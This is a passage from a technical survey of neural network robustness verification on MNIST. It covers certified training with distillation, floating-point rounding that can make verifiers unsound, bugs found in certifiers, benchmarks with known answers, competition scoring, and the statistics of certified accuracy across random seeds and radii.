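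In 2026, De Palma tried to recover some of the lost accuracy with distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. The teacher was an adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the student. Such a network is accurate but almost impossible to verify. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher had a clean accuracy of 88.23%, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images.

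The student imitates the teacher's features, which are the values that enter the last layer. Let t_i be the teacher's value of feature i on the clean image. For the student, the method computes a lower value a_i and an upper value b_i by mixing the feature on an attacked image with its interval bounds, using the same α as CC-IBP. The full loss is

L_CC-IBP + (5/n) · Σ max[(a_i − t_i)², (b_i − t_i)²],

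where n is the number of features. The second term penalises the student for the larger of the two distances from the teacher. The first term keeps the student verifiable.

At 2/255, distillation raised the average clean accuracy over six runs from 79.83% to 81.59% and the average certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by about one point and certified accuracy hardly changed. The teacher had to be robust, because in a single run with an ordinarily trained teacher, the student had similar clean accuracy but a certified accuracy of 62.52%, lower than without any teacher. De Palma didn't test the method on MNIST, where it could recover less than a point of clean accuracy.

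## Checking the verifier itself

Most certified accuracies for MNIST rest on the assumptions that the verifier has no bugs and that the network computes with exact real numbers. Researchers have found bugs in several well-known verifiers, and deployed networks almost never use exact arithmetic.

### Rounding and the order of additions

Most networks run in floating-point arithmetic, often in single precision, which keeps 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. After every operation, the processor rounds the result to a number the format can hold. Just above 2^24 = 16,777,216, single precision can represent only even whole numbers, so 16,777,217 can't be stored exactly.

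Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show the effect with the sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which is exactly 1. In single precision, a computer that works from left to right rounds 2^24 + 1 back to 2^24, subtracts 2^24 and gets 0. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 1. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning the grouping of the terms can change the result. Double precision, with 53 binary digits, gives 1 either way, but the same error occurs when 2^53 replaces 2^24.

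A first-layer neuron in a fully connected MNIST classifier adds 784 products. A graphics processor splits this sum among many threads and combines their partial results in an order that depends on the hardware and software library, and that sometimes changes between runs. Because each addition is rounded, the same network can give slightly different logits for the same image on two machines. The difference rarely matters when the margin is large, but a complete verifier will prove a property even if its smallest margin is a millionth, and rounding errors can be larger than that.

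Verifiers can protect their own calculations from rounding errors with outward rounding, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. If a verifier calculates 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right, the addition gives the range from 2^24 to 2^24 + 2, and the subtraction leaves the range from 0 to 2. This contains both the exact answer, 1, and the computed answer, 0. If the verifier subtracts first, no rounding occurs and its range is the single number 1, which is the exact answer but excludes the 0 that a machine gets when it works from left to right.

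Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the exact network, and practically sound if they hold for whatever the deployed network computes. They know of no verifier that is practically sound when the order of operations varies unpredictably. Zombori and colleagues, Jia and Rinard, and Szász and colleagues have shown that someone can deliberately build a network whose behavior in use differs from the behavior a verifier checked.

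### A certifier with proved code

Programming mistakes can produce false certificates too. Tobler and colleagues found three flaws in the published code for Leino and colleagues' Lipschitz check, which certifies an image if every margin exceeds the radius times a Lipschitz bound.

The most serious flaw made the code underestimate the Lipschitz bound when a layer had very small weights. Tobler and colleagues demonstrated this by rescaling the weights of an ordinary, non-robust MNIST network while leaving its behaviour essentially unchanged. The code then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at L2 radius 1.58, far above the 62.8% that Leino and colleagues achieved with a network trained for the purpose. Attacks found counterexamples for 8,682 of the certified images.

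The second flaw was that the code certified an image at every radius when all ten logits were equal, although even a tiny change could then decide the label. The third was that the Lipschitz bound of a network with extremely small weights could round to exactly zero.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a language in which the programmer states each procedure's guarantees and an automatic prover checks that the code meets them. The main guarantee is that if the program certifies a list of logits at radius ε, no image within ε of the original can get a different label. The program calculates with exact fractions, and where it shortens one to save time, it adds the resulting error to the bound.

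The program also needs an upper bound on each layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a change in its input. An easy upper bound is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, but for a layer of 128 neurons this can be √128, or 11.3, times too large. Gram iteration tightens the bound by repeatedly replacing the weight matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the spectral norm each time. After 11 rounds, the spectral norm has been raised to the power 2^11 = 2,048. Taking the 2,048th root of the final matrix's Frobenius norm gives a bound on the original spectral norm that is at most about 1.001 times too large.

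On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, the proved program certified 95.74% of the test images at L2 radius 0.3, only slightly less than the original code's 95.76%. Computing the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes, after which each image took about 8 milliseconds. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, and its proof relies on a few standard facts of linear algebra that are assumed rather than proved. The proof also assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic.

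### False certificates on MNIST

Lipschitz bounds usually overestimate how far a margin can fall, so the slack might absorb any rounding in the network. Murray tested this on the same MNIST network and on networks for two other datasets, using the certifier that Tobler and colleagues had proved correct.

The first search moved test images towards the boundary between two labels, where the margin is nearly zero. It found false certificates for all three networks, but only at L2 radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. Changing one pixel by a single grey level moves an image by 0.004, about 2,000 times the largest of these radii. When the networks ran in half precision, which keeps only 11 binary digits, false certificates appeared at radii of up to 0.009.

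Murray then looked for false certificates that a user might encounter. For each certified test image, an attack searched the 8-bit images within the standard radius, 0.3 for MNIST, and found no counterexample on any of the three networks. An attack can't prove that none exists, but the result is plausible because the rounding errors were tiny and most images passed the check by a wide margin.

In the third experiment, Murray altered the weights of the MNIST network so that its rounding errors became about a million times larger, while its behaviour in exact arithmetic barely changed. The altered network classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. The attack found counterexamples for 24 of those, and the true number of false certificates may be higher. More careful arithmetic in the certifier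 would not have prevented the false certificates, because the certifier did not account for rounding in the network.

### A separate bound on rounding error

Using a larger Lipschitz bound wouldn't solve the problem. A Lipschitz bound says that two very close images must have very close outputs, but rounding can move an output by a fixed amount however close the images are. Murray therefore keeps the Lipschitz bound for the exact network and subtracts a separate allowance for rounding. The check becomes

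computed margin at x − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

E₁ bounds the difference between the computed and exact margins at the original image x. Lε bounds how far the exact margin can fall between x and any other image in the ball, and E₂ bounds the difference between the exact and computed margins at that other image. If the computed margin at x is greater than the sum of these three bounds, the computed margin is positive throughout the ball.

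The method finds E₁ and E₂ by tracking the rounding error through the network. One operation in single precision has a relative error of at most 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. A sum of 784 products can have an error roughly 784 times as large, or 0.005% of the sum of the products' absolute values. Each layer can multiply the errors it receives by about its spectral norm, and then adds its own. The method also checks that no value becomes too large for the format.

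The error bound for a sum holds for every order of addition, so it covers the example of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. The bound assumes standard rounding, and Murray leaves fused operations and specialised hardware for later work.

The allowance makes some images harder to certify. The user can recover part of the loss by also running the network in double precision and replacing some worst-case estimates with measurements. The table gives certified accuracies for single-precision networks.

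| Dataset and L2 radius | No allowance for rounding | Worst-case allowance | Allowance using measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST (greyscale clothing), 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

For MNIST, the loss is at most a quarter of a percentage point. It is much larger for CIFAR-10 because rounding error grows with the overall size of the input, and CIFAR-10 inputs are large compared with the radius. On the altered MNIST network, the new check certified nothing at radius 0.3, so it removed all 24 false certificates along with the rest. In half precision, it certified nothing on any network because the possible error in a sum of 784 products rises to about 40%.

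Murray's certifier is fast enough to be practical. It computes the spectral norms in double precision while tracking the errors, which takes 5.5 seconds for the MNIST network, and then certifies each image in 2 to 5 milliseconds. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a program for checking mathematical proofs, but the certifier is ordinary Python code that has no machine-checked proof.

Few other verifiers allow for rounding error. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among those that assume exact arithmetic, both in the network and in their own calculations. ERAN, the toolkit that includes DeepPoly, does account for rounding, but its allowances can grow quickly. At an L∞ radius of about 0.011, it certified 97.09% of MNIST images in double precision and 90.46% in single precision. On Fashion MNIST, at a slightly smaller radius, it certified 49.43% in double precision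 and 0.02% in single precision.

### Problems with known answers

A false proof is hard to notice when nobody knows the right answer. If one tool reports "proved" and the others run out of time, the competition organisers have no counterexample to refute it. Several groups have therefore built test problems whose answers are known in advance.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) contains problems with hidden counterexamples, so a verifier that reports "proved" on one of them is wrong. Its designers chose the counterexamples first, then trained networks to misclassify them while remaining correct and robust on most other inputs. This training keeps ordinary attacks from finding the counterexamples, so the verifier has to start its real analysis. The benchmark has 206 planted counterexamples in 26 networks and exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. The competition has adopted a version of it,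 and Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 edition added a residual network, in which some connections skip layers.

The SAT ReLU benchmark tests for both kinds of wrong answer. According to Kaulen and colleagues, its designer generated 50 logical puzzles with a solution and 50 without, each with up to 100 variables, and translated them into ReLU networks much as the proof of NP-completeness does. A network has a counterexample exactly when its puzzle has a solution. These networks are very different from digit classifiers, so a good score doesn't show that a tool is reliable on MNIST, but a wrong answer is still clear evidence of a fault in the tool.

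*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach to hidden counterexamples. Its framework, VeriStress-GT, builds networks that are robust by design but hard to verify. One construction contains many pairs of neurons like P and Q in the two-pixel network, so the error from relaxing each neuron separately accumulates. Another uses mixed-integer programming to find the distance to the nearest counterexample, then sets the radius just below that distance.

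They ran five verifiers on 225 robust instances, with ten minutes for each.

| Verifier | Proved | Wrongly refuted | Undecided | Error or unsupported network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the wrong refutations to numerical tolerances. Solvers usually treat a constraint as satisfied if it fails by a tiny amount, so an image just outside the true counterexample region can pass as a counterexample. This happened, for example, when the radius was 99.9% of the exact distance.

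Not all of the "known" answers are equally certain, though. The exact distances come from a numerical solver, which has its own tolerances. For 22 instances with polynomial networks, the researchers checked robustness by searching for a boundary crossing from 50 starting points. Finding no crossing this way is strong evidence of robustness but not a proof.

Troxell and colleagues found the more dangerous fault when they set the radius just above the exact distance, so that a counterexample had to exist. One verifier, which they don't name, sometimes still reported "proved". For an MNIST digit, a verifier should report "proved" only after ruling out all nine rivals, but in one preliminary step this one returned the result for the last rival it had checked. If the classifier could be made to read a 7 as a 1 but not as a 9, the last rival, the verifier could therefore declare the 7 robust. The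 developers have since fixed the bug.

### Wrong answers in the 2025 competition

The competition settles disagreements by testing each reported counterexample on the network in ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for running trained models. In 2025, some counterexamples violated the property on the machine where they were found but not on the organisers' machine, because the two machines rounded numbers differently. Kaulen and colleagues write that they had not seen this in earlier years.

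They therefore scored the results twice, first accepting a counterexample only if it violated the property with no tolerance when replayed, then also accepting any that missed by up to 10⁻⁶. The table gives the number of incorrect results in the main track, including cases where a tool claimed a counterexample but didn't supply one.

| Tool | Zero tolerance | Tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
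| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

SobolBox accounts for most of the errors because it isn't a sound verifier. It samples inputs, refines the most extreme outputs it finds, and reports "proved" if none of them violates the property. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound.

For the other tools, the second column overstates the number of bugs. The organisers counted fewer of each tool's proofs as correct, and its errors rose by the same number, so all the extra errors are "proved" answers that the looser rule overturned. Some of those proofs may be right. If the smallest margin is 5 × 10⁻⁷, the property is true in exact arithmetic, but a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ allows the image with that margin to count as a counterexample. At such small margins, whether the property holds for the deployed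 network depends on the machine that runs it.

Even the counts in the second column are small compared with the number of problems solved. NeuralSAT had 17 incorrect results and more than 2,400 correct ones. But these counts include only errors that another tool's counterexample exposed or that came from a missing counterexample, so a false proof still counted as correct if no other tool found a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues plan to explore using the known answers, where they exist, in future scoring.

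### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the classifier on it, but a verifier that reports only "proved" provides nothing to check. Some verifiers can now write out a proof, which a much simpler program then checks without repeating the search.

The proof for the two-pixel network, whose margin is 0.05 + P − Q, would list the two cases from the split on Q. A counterexample would need a margin of zero or less. Combining that condition with the inequalities for P and Q gives 0.05 ≤ 0 when z ≤ 0, and 0.25 ≤ 0 when z ≥ 0. Both are impossible, so no counterexample exists.

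In a larger network, the verifier may need to multiply the inequalities by different numbers before they add up to a contradiction. Farkas' lemma, a standard theorem, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The verifier finds these multipliers and writes them into the proof. The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole perturbation set, that every inequality follows from the network, and that the weighted sum is impossible. If the checker uses exact fractions, a rounding error in the verifier can't make it accept a false proof, though it can make a valid proof fail.

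The checker doesn't need gradient descent, branching rules or GPU code, so it can be short. This matters because, according to Tobler and colleagues, proving a program correct takes about ten times the work of writing it. Their own certifier follows the same principle of proving a small checker correct instead of a large algorithm.

The main drawbacks are storage and checking time. A counterexample for an MNIST classifier is a list of 784 numbers, but a proof of robustness needs an entry for every case in the search. If a search ends with 50,000 cases and each needs 10,000 multipliers of 8 bytes, the proof takes 4 gigabytes. Exact fractions also slow the arithmetic. For a CIFAR-10 network, the exact-fraction certifier took 19 hours to compute its Lipschitz bounds, while Murray's double-precision method took 19.5 seconds to compute the norms.

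Kaulen and colleagues describe requiring proofs for "proved" answers as a longer-term goal of the competition. Such proofs would expose errors like the one with the nine rivals, as long as the checker reads the property file correctly. They wouldn't reveal a radius entered in the wrong units, and they would still apply only to the network as computed in exact arithmetic unless they allowed for rounding.

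### Practical checks

Anyone relying on a verification result should replay each counterexample in the deployed runtime, with its usual precision, hardware and settings. If the label doesn't change there, the counterexample may depend on rounding or on a solver's tolerance. The image is still worth examining, since its margin must be close to zero.

For proofs, it helps to use a verifier with outward rounding, or at least to run it in double precision. Fixing the order of operations in the deployed runtime, where the software allows it, also makes the result reproducible.

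A second tool can catch mistakes in the first, provided the two work differently. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. Agreement between two such tools, especially if they share code, is weaker evidence than agreement between one of them and a mixed-integer solver. Running both tools on a few problems with planted counterexamples is an easy additional test.

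The proof should establish a margin larger than the possible rounding error, not just a positive one. Subtracting 0.001 from the last layer's bias for the correct class lowers every margin by 0.001, so a proof that the modified network's margins are positive shows that the original margins exceed 0.001. The amount subtracted should come from a rounding-error bound such as Murray's. Comparing single- and double-precision logits on the test images gives a rough idea of the error, but it can miss the worst case within the perturbation set.

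## Measuring certified accuracy and comparing results on MNIST

A verifier checks one image at a time. To compute certified accuracy, researchers choose a set of images, count the outcomes and divide. Two careful groups can get different figures for the same network.

Suppose a researcher takes 100 test images and one radius. The network misclassifies 2 of them before any change. Of the other 98, the verifier refutes 5, proves 88 and runs out of time on 5. Then

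certified accuracy = proved / all images = 88/100 = 88%,
upper limit = (proved + undecided) / all images = 93/100 = 93%.

The true robust accuracy on these 100 images is between 88% and 93%. A longer time limit can narrow the range from either side by turning timeouts into proofs or counterexamples.

Some researchers divide by the 98 correctly classified images instead, which gives 89.8%. Bosman, Berger and colleagues do this in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. The choice matters when the classifier is inaccurate. One of the 12 MNIST networks they studied has a test accuracy of 75.7%, so its certified accuracy can't exceed 75.7%, but it could still score 100% by this measure.

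The verification competition also publishes the percentage of instances that each tool solved, and finding a counterexample counts as solving an instance. In the example, the tool solved 93 of 98 instances, or 94.9%. This percentage measures the tool's performance, not the network's robustness, because a verifier could score 100% on a network that has a counterexample next to every digit.

### How much 100 images can show

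Verification is slow, so many papers test only 100 images. If a verifier proves that a classifier is robust on 93 of 100 randomly chosen images, the 95% confidence interval (Wilson's formula) for the rate on new digits runs from about 86% to 97%. With the same rate on all 10,000 test images, the interval extends about half a percentage point on either side of 93%.

Timeouts widen the range further. In the example above, the interval around the 88 proved images starts at 80%, and the interval around the upper limit of 93 ends at 97%, so the robust accuracy on new digits could plausibly be anywhere in between.

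Comparing two networks on the same images removes some of the noise, because only the images on which they differ matter. Suppose network A succeeds on 10 images where B fails, and B succeeds on 5 where A fails, so A leads by five images. If the two networks were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 30% of the time. A comparison of two verifiers on one network is easier to interpret. If one verifier proves robustness on every image the other does and on three more, it is stronger on that set, and chance matters only when generalising to other images.

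Many papers use the first 100 test images, which makes results easy to reproduce, but these images aren't a random sample. MNIST's creators describe the first 5,000 test images as cleaner and easier than the last 5,000, so results on the first 100 may be slightly better than they would be on the full test set.

### Ten networks that differ only in the random seed

A random seed, which researchers usually treat as unimportant, fixes a network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the training images. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their seed. All ten were four-layer residual networks, trained in the ordinary way until test accuracy reached 99.4%. They then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN for up to five minutes on each of the first 100 test images.

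| L∞ radius | Mean share proved | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The ten test accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. At radius 0.007, the standard deviation of certified robustness was about 500 times as large, similar to that of ten numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 100. With this much variation, ten runs give a 95% interval for the mean of very roughly 34% to 75%.

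Much of this spread comes from the choice of radius. Between 0.006 and 0.008, the mean falls by 59 points, so a seed that shifts the provable radius of every image by 0.001, a quarter of one grey level, changes the result by about 30 points. The provable radius itself differs between seeds by something like 14%, a noticeable but much smaller difference.

The seeds may also have more effect on how hard the networks are to verify than on how easy they are to fool. Another ordinarily trained MNIST network, discussed at the start, still classified about 92% of images correctly under attacks of radius 0.03, more than four times the radius used here. Counterexamples at 0.007 are therefore probably rare, and the verifier probably ran out of time on most of the images it didn't prove. Le and Cao can't confirm this because they report only how many images the verifier proved, not how many had counterexamples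 or timed out.

### Is the comparison with certified training like for like?

Le and Cao compare their standard deviations with the largest improvements in 11 papers on certified robustness. Those improvements range from 2.04 to 9.85 percentage points, and none of the papers reports a confidence interval. A statistical test shows that the MNIST spread is larger than the biggest improvement, so they conclude that such improvements are probably unconvincing.

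The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The 11 papers are about certified training, Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing, which all produce classifiers meant to be certified. Le and Cao's networks had no such training. The customary MNIST radius of 0.3 is also 43 times as large as 0.007, and Le and Cao list the improvements without their radii or datasets. They measured variation where ordinary networks go from mostly provable to mostly unprovable, and a certified network at its training radius need not be close to such a sharp change.

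Limited evidence suggests that certified training varies much less. When Mao and colleagues reran interval training at radius 0.3, their certified accuracy was within a tenth of a percentage point of the original. Two runs can't establish a standard deviation, but they would be very unlikely to agree this closely if the spread were 29 points.

A fair test would train two certified methods with ten seeds each, at a customary radius, and compare the difference between the methods with the spread across seeds within each. This is practical on MNIST, where interval training at radius 0.3 takes about 43 minutes per run. At that rate, 20 runs would take around 14 hours on one consumer graphics card, plus the time for verification. Until someone runs this test, a lead of a few tenths of a point from single runs is weak evidence that one method is better. Le and Cao's advice to report the uncertainty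 is right whatever the test shows.

They also tested whether the seeds that did well on some images did well on others. They split the 100 images into two halves and compared each network's number of proved images in each half. On MNIST the correlation was at least 0.966 at every radius, so a network that did well on one half did well on the other. On a dataset for detecting frost in Mars photographs, the correlation fell as low as 0.311.

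Le and Cao object to picking the best seed after verification, because that amounts to tuning on the test set. The objection is decisive when comparing training methods. But a certificate applies to a particular network rather than to its training method, so someone who only needs one good digit reader can train ten networks and keep the best, as long as the reported certified accuracy is measured on images that weren't used to choose it.

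### The critical radius of each image

Certified accuracy at one radius is a single point on the curve of certified accuracy against radius. Bosman and colleagues measured the whole curve by finding each image's critical radius, the largest radius at which the network provably keeps the correct label. If an image has a critical radius of 0.05, the verifier can prove it robust at 0.03, and a counterexample exists at 0.07. Certified accuracy at any radius ε is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and whose critical radius is at least ε.

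Bosman and colleagues used bisection to search a grid of 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399, in steps of 0.002, or about half a grey level. At each step, the verifier tests a radius in the middle of the remaining range. If it proves robustness there, the search continues among the larger radii, and if it finds a counterexample, among the smaller ones. If the verifier proves robustness at 0.003 but finds a counterexample at 0.005, the search records 0.003. Without timeouts, eight queries are enough.

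Timeouts complicate this, because a query that never finishes doesn't rule anything out. Bosman and colleagues therefore ran several queries at once and cancelled any that another query's result had made unnecessary. The average time per image fell from 2.7 hours with one query at a time to 1.9 hours with two and 1.2 hours with eight, though running eight used more than twice as much processor time as running two.

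They applied this to 12 fully connected MNIST networks with ordinary training, using the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images that each network classified correctly. Of the 2,301 network-image pairs, 61 ended with a gap caused by a timeout or another failure. For the rest, the critical radius is known to within one step of the grid.

The curves can cross, so which network looks better can depend on the radius, and comparing networks at only one radius can be misleading. On the training images, at radius 0.012, one network was robust on 100% of the images it classified correctly and another on 93%. At radius 0.04, the figures were 49% for the first network and 66% for the second.

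For 11 of the 12 networks, the critical radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the radii form a bell curve. Most digits then have fairly small radii and a few have much larger ones. Bosman and colleagues suggest that researchers could use this to estimate a network's robustness from a limited number of images. That seems reasonable for the middle of the distribution, but the evidence is weak for the tails, where the most fragile digits are, because the test only failed to reject the log-normal shape with about 100 images per network. Most of the adversarially trained networks did not follow the pattern.

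The fragile digits also differed between networks. On test images, the rank correlation between two networks' critical radii averaged 0.39 and was only 0.13 for one pair. If two papers test different samples of digits, part of the difference between their results may come from the samples.

MNIST is still useful for measuring critical radii because complete verification can take too long on networks for other datasets. When Bosman and colleagues tried convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, verification was too slow to give dependable distributions of the radii.

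### The annual competition

Verification papers differ in their networks, images, time limits and computers. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, held every year since 2020, standardises most of these. Research groups propose benchmarks and submit tools, and the organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Each team can choose a machine with a graphics processor or one with more processor cores.

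On each benchmark, a tool gains points for correct answers and loses points for wrong ones. The tool with the highest total gets a benchmark score of 100, and the others get scores in proportion to their totals, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080. Speed doesn't affect the score as long as the tool answers within the time limit. The main track contains the benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for.

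The 2025 main track had 16 benchmarks and a maximum score of 1,600, and the July 2026 main track had 24 and a maximum of 2,400. The table combines Kaulen and colleagues' results for 2025 with Ladner and colleagues' for 2026. The percentages show how close each tool came to the maximum score.

| Tool | 2025 score | Share of maximum | 2026 score | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 97.9% | 2,344.0 | 97.7% |
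| Vibecheck | | | 2,278.6 | 94.9% |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 76.8% | 1,813.6 | 75.6% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 89.4% | 1,725.5 | 71.9% |
| NNV | 796.4 | 49.8% | 1,149.5 | 47.9% |
| CORA | 987.2 | 61.7% | 1,055.5 | 44.0% |
| Bright | | | 1,000.5 | 41.7% |
| n2v | | | 984.5 | 41.0% |
| SuperSimple | | | 665.3 | 27.7% |
| ACT | | | 650.3 | 27.1% |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 46.3% | 489.3 | 20.4% |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 37.1% | 450.8 | 18.8% |
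| Agate | | | 0 | 0% |

The 2025 scores use the stricter rule for counterexamples. With a small tolerance, nnenum and NNV swap ranks. In 2026 the organisers compromised by giving full points to a counterexample that violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, but not letting it overturn another tool's proof.

A team at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the newcomer in second place, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Vibecheck had no incorrect results in the main track.

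A tool's rank can depend on one benchmark. In 2026, NeuralSAT finished 88 points behind PyRAT. NeuralSAT solved 963 of 1,080 instances on a benchmark of sentence classifiers, but 86 results counted as incorrect and reduced its score there from about 89 to zero. If it had answered "undecided" on those 86, it would have come third. Agate scored zero overall because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid, even though it produced 254 correct proofs.

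Scores from different years are hard to compare, because the benchmarks change and every score is relative to that year's best tool. Developers also choose the settings for their own tools, so someone who runs the same tool with default settings on a new network may get worse results. NeuralSAT is an exception, since its developers don't tune it for particular benchmarks.

### MNIST's remaining place in the competition

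Three of the 24 main benchmarks in 2026 still used MNIST classifiers, and only one of those three used MNIST classifiers exclusively. SuperSimple, listed in the last column, is a deliberately basic tool that runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits a problem into cases.

| Benchmark | Share based on MNIST | Instances | Solved by the best tool | Solved by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
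| Distribution shift | All | 72 | 72 | 61 |
| CORA | One of three datasets | 180 | 152 | 147 |
| ReluSplitter | One of four sources | 120 | 120 | 52 |

Six tools solved every distribution-shift instance, so that benchmark no longer distinguishes the leading tools. On the CORA benchmark, which allows an average of 30 seconds per instance, an attack and linear bounds solve nearly as many instances as the best verifier. Ladner and colleagues explain that one purpose of SuperSimple is to identify benchmarks that have become too easy to measure progress.

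ReluSplitter is meant to make old benchmark problems useful again. It rewrites a network from an earlier benchmark so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes the property harder to prove without changing whether it holds. SuperSimple solved fewer than half of these instances, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all of them.

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, about 240 times as many as the MNIST networks in the CORA benchmark. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for VGG-16. Some of these properties allow only a single pixel to change, and even a huge network has few unstable neurons when its input can change so little. The result therefore doesn't show that VGG-16 is easier to verify than a digit classifier, which was tested on different properties.

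### Whether one verifier is enough

*Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, from Leiden University, measures what each verifier adds to the others as well as how many instances it solves, because a ranking by solved instances alone can hide a tool's value. Suppose tool A solves 80 images, B solves 78 of the same 80, and C solves 60, including 10 that neither A nor B can solve. B ranks second, but someone who already has A gains nothing from B and ten images from C. The paper therefore measures each tool's marginal contribution, which is the number of instances a set of tools would lose without it, and its Shapley value, which averages its contribution over all possible combinations with the other tools.

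By these measures, *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* concludes that the best verifiers complement one another and that none consistently outperforms the rest. The same was true in the 2022 competition, where nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many instances with fully connected networks that the other could not.

In the 2026 results, α,β-CROWN had the top score, alone or tied, on 21 of the 24 main benchmarks. The largest exception was a benchmark of small vision transformers, on which ACT proved all 200 instances and α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT's lead there is uncertain because ten of its results on other benchmarks counted as incorrect, and this benchmark is poorly suited to exposing false proofs, since its designers removed images for which an attack had found a counterexample. For a standard MNIST classifier, it makes sense to start with α,β-CROWN. A second tool is worth trying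 on the images it leaves undecided, since the totals alone don't show how many of those a different method would settle.

### Why L∞ results on MNIST are so high

The best networks for MNIST reach a certified accuracy of 94% at radius 0.3, a radius at which a CIFAR-10 classifier would be useless. This is possible on MNIST mainly because a simple threshold restores most pixels to their original values.

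In 2017, Aleksander Madry and colleagues found that the first layer of their adversarially trained MNIST network had learned to apply thresholds to the pixels. A year later, Lukas Schott and colleagues reported that rounding the pixels to black or white before classification gave almost as much L∞ robustness as Madry's training. Thresholding doesn't protect against changes large enough to move a pixel across the threshold, and Schott's team found that Madry's network was still easy to fool with L2 changes. It was also less robust than an ordinary network when an adversary could change a few pixels by any amount.

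A high L∞ score on MNIST can therefore come from a property of the images that most other datasets lack. Anyone who proposes a new training method should check whether it still helps under L2 or on a dataset with many intermediate grey levels.

### What carries over to larger images

Ladner and colleagues give results for six networks with certified training. α,β-CROWN checked each network on 10,000 test images, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. The last column adds the undecided images to the certified ones.

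| Dataset and L∞ radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
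| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

TinyImageNet has 200 classes of small colour photographs. The better of its two networks has a certified accuracy of 28.35% at a radius of one colour level.

In the first two rows, timeouts leave it unclear which network is more robust. The standard network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide one's, but resolving the undecided images could reverse that order. The certified figures show only that the standard network is easier to verify. This problem is smaller for the best networks on MNIST, where far fewer images are left undecided.

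The ranking of training methods on MNIST doesn't reliably hold on other datasets. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, MTL-IBP led plain interval training by more than eight percentage points on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, but by only 11 images in 10,000 on MNIST at radius 0.1. A researcher who tested only on MNIST could easily conclude that the choice between the two methods hardly matters.

Results about verification methods carry over better from MNIST to other image datasets. A verifier bug that produces a false proof on a digit can also produce one on a photograph. A tighter relaxation is tighter for any network of the same kind, though how much it helps is less predictable.

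### The case for keeping MNIST

MNIST is a poor place to demonstrate that a training method is the best available, because the leading methods are now almost level.

MNIST is still a good test of whether a method works at all. Training takes minutes or hours, so a student with one graphics card can repeat an experiment with many seeds. Complete verifiers can often determine the exact robust accuracy, so researchers can measure how far a new bound is from the true value instead of only comparing it with another bound. Measuring critical radii, as Bosman and colleagues did, is feasible on MNIST but not yet on CIFAR-10.

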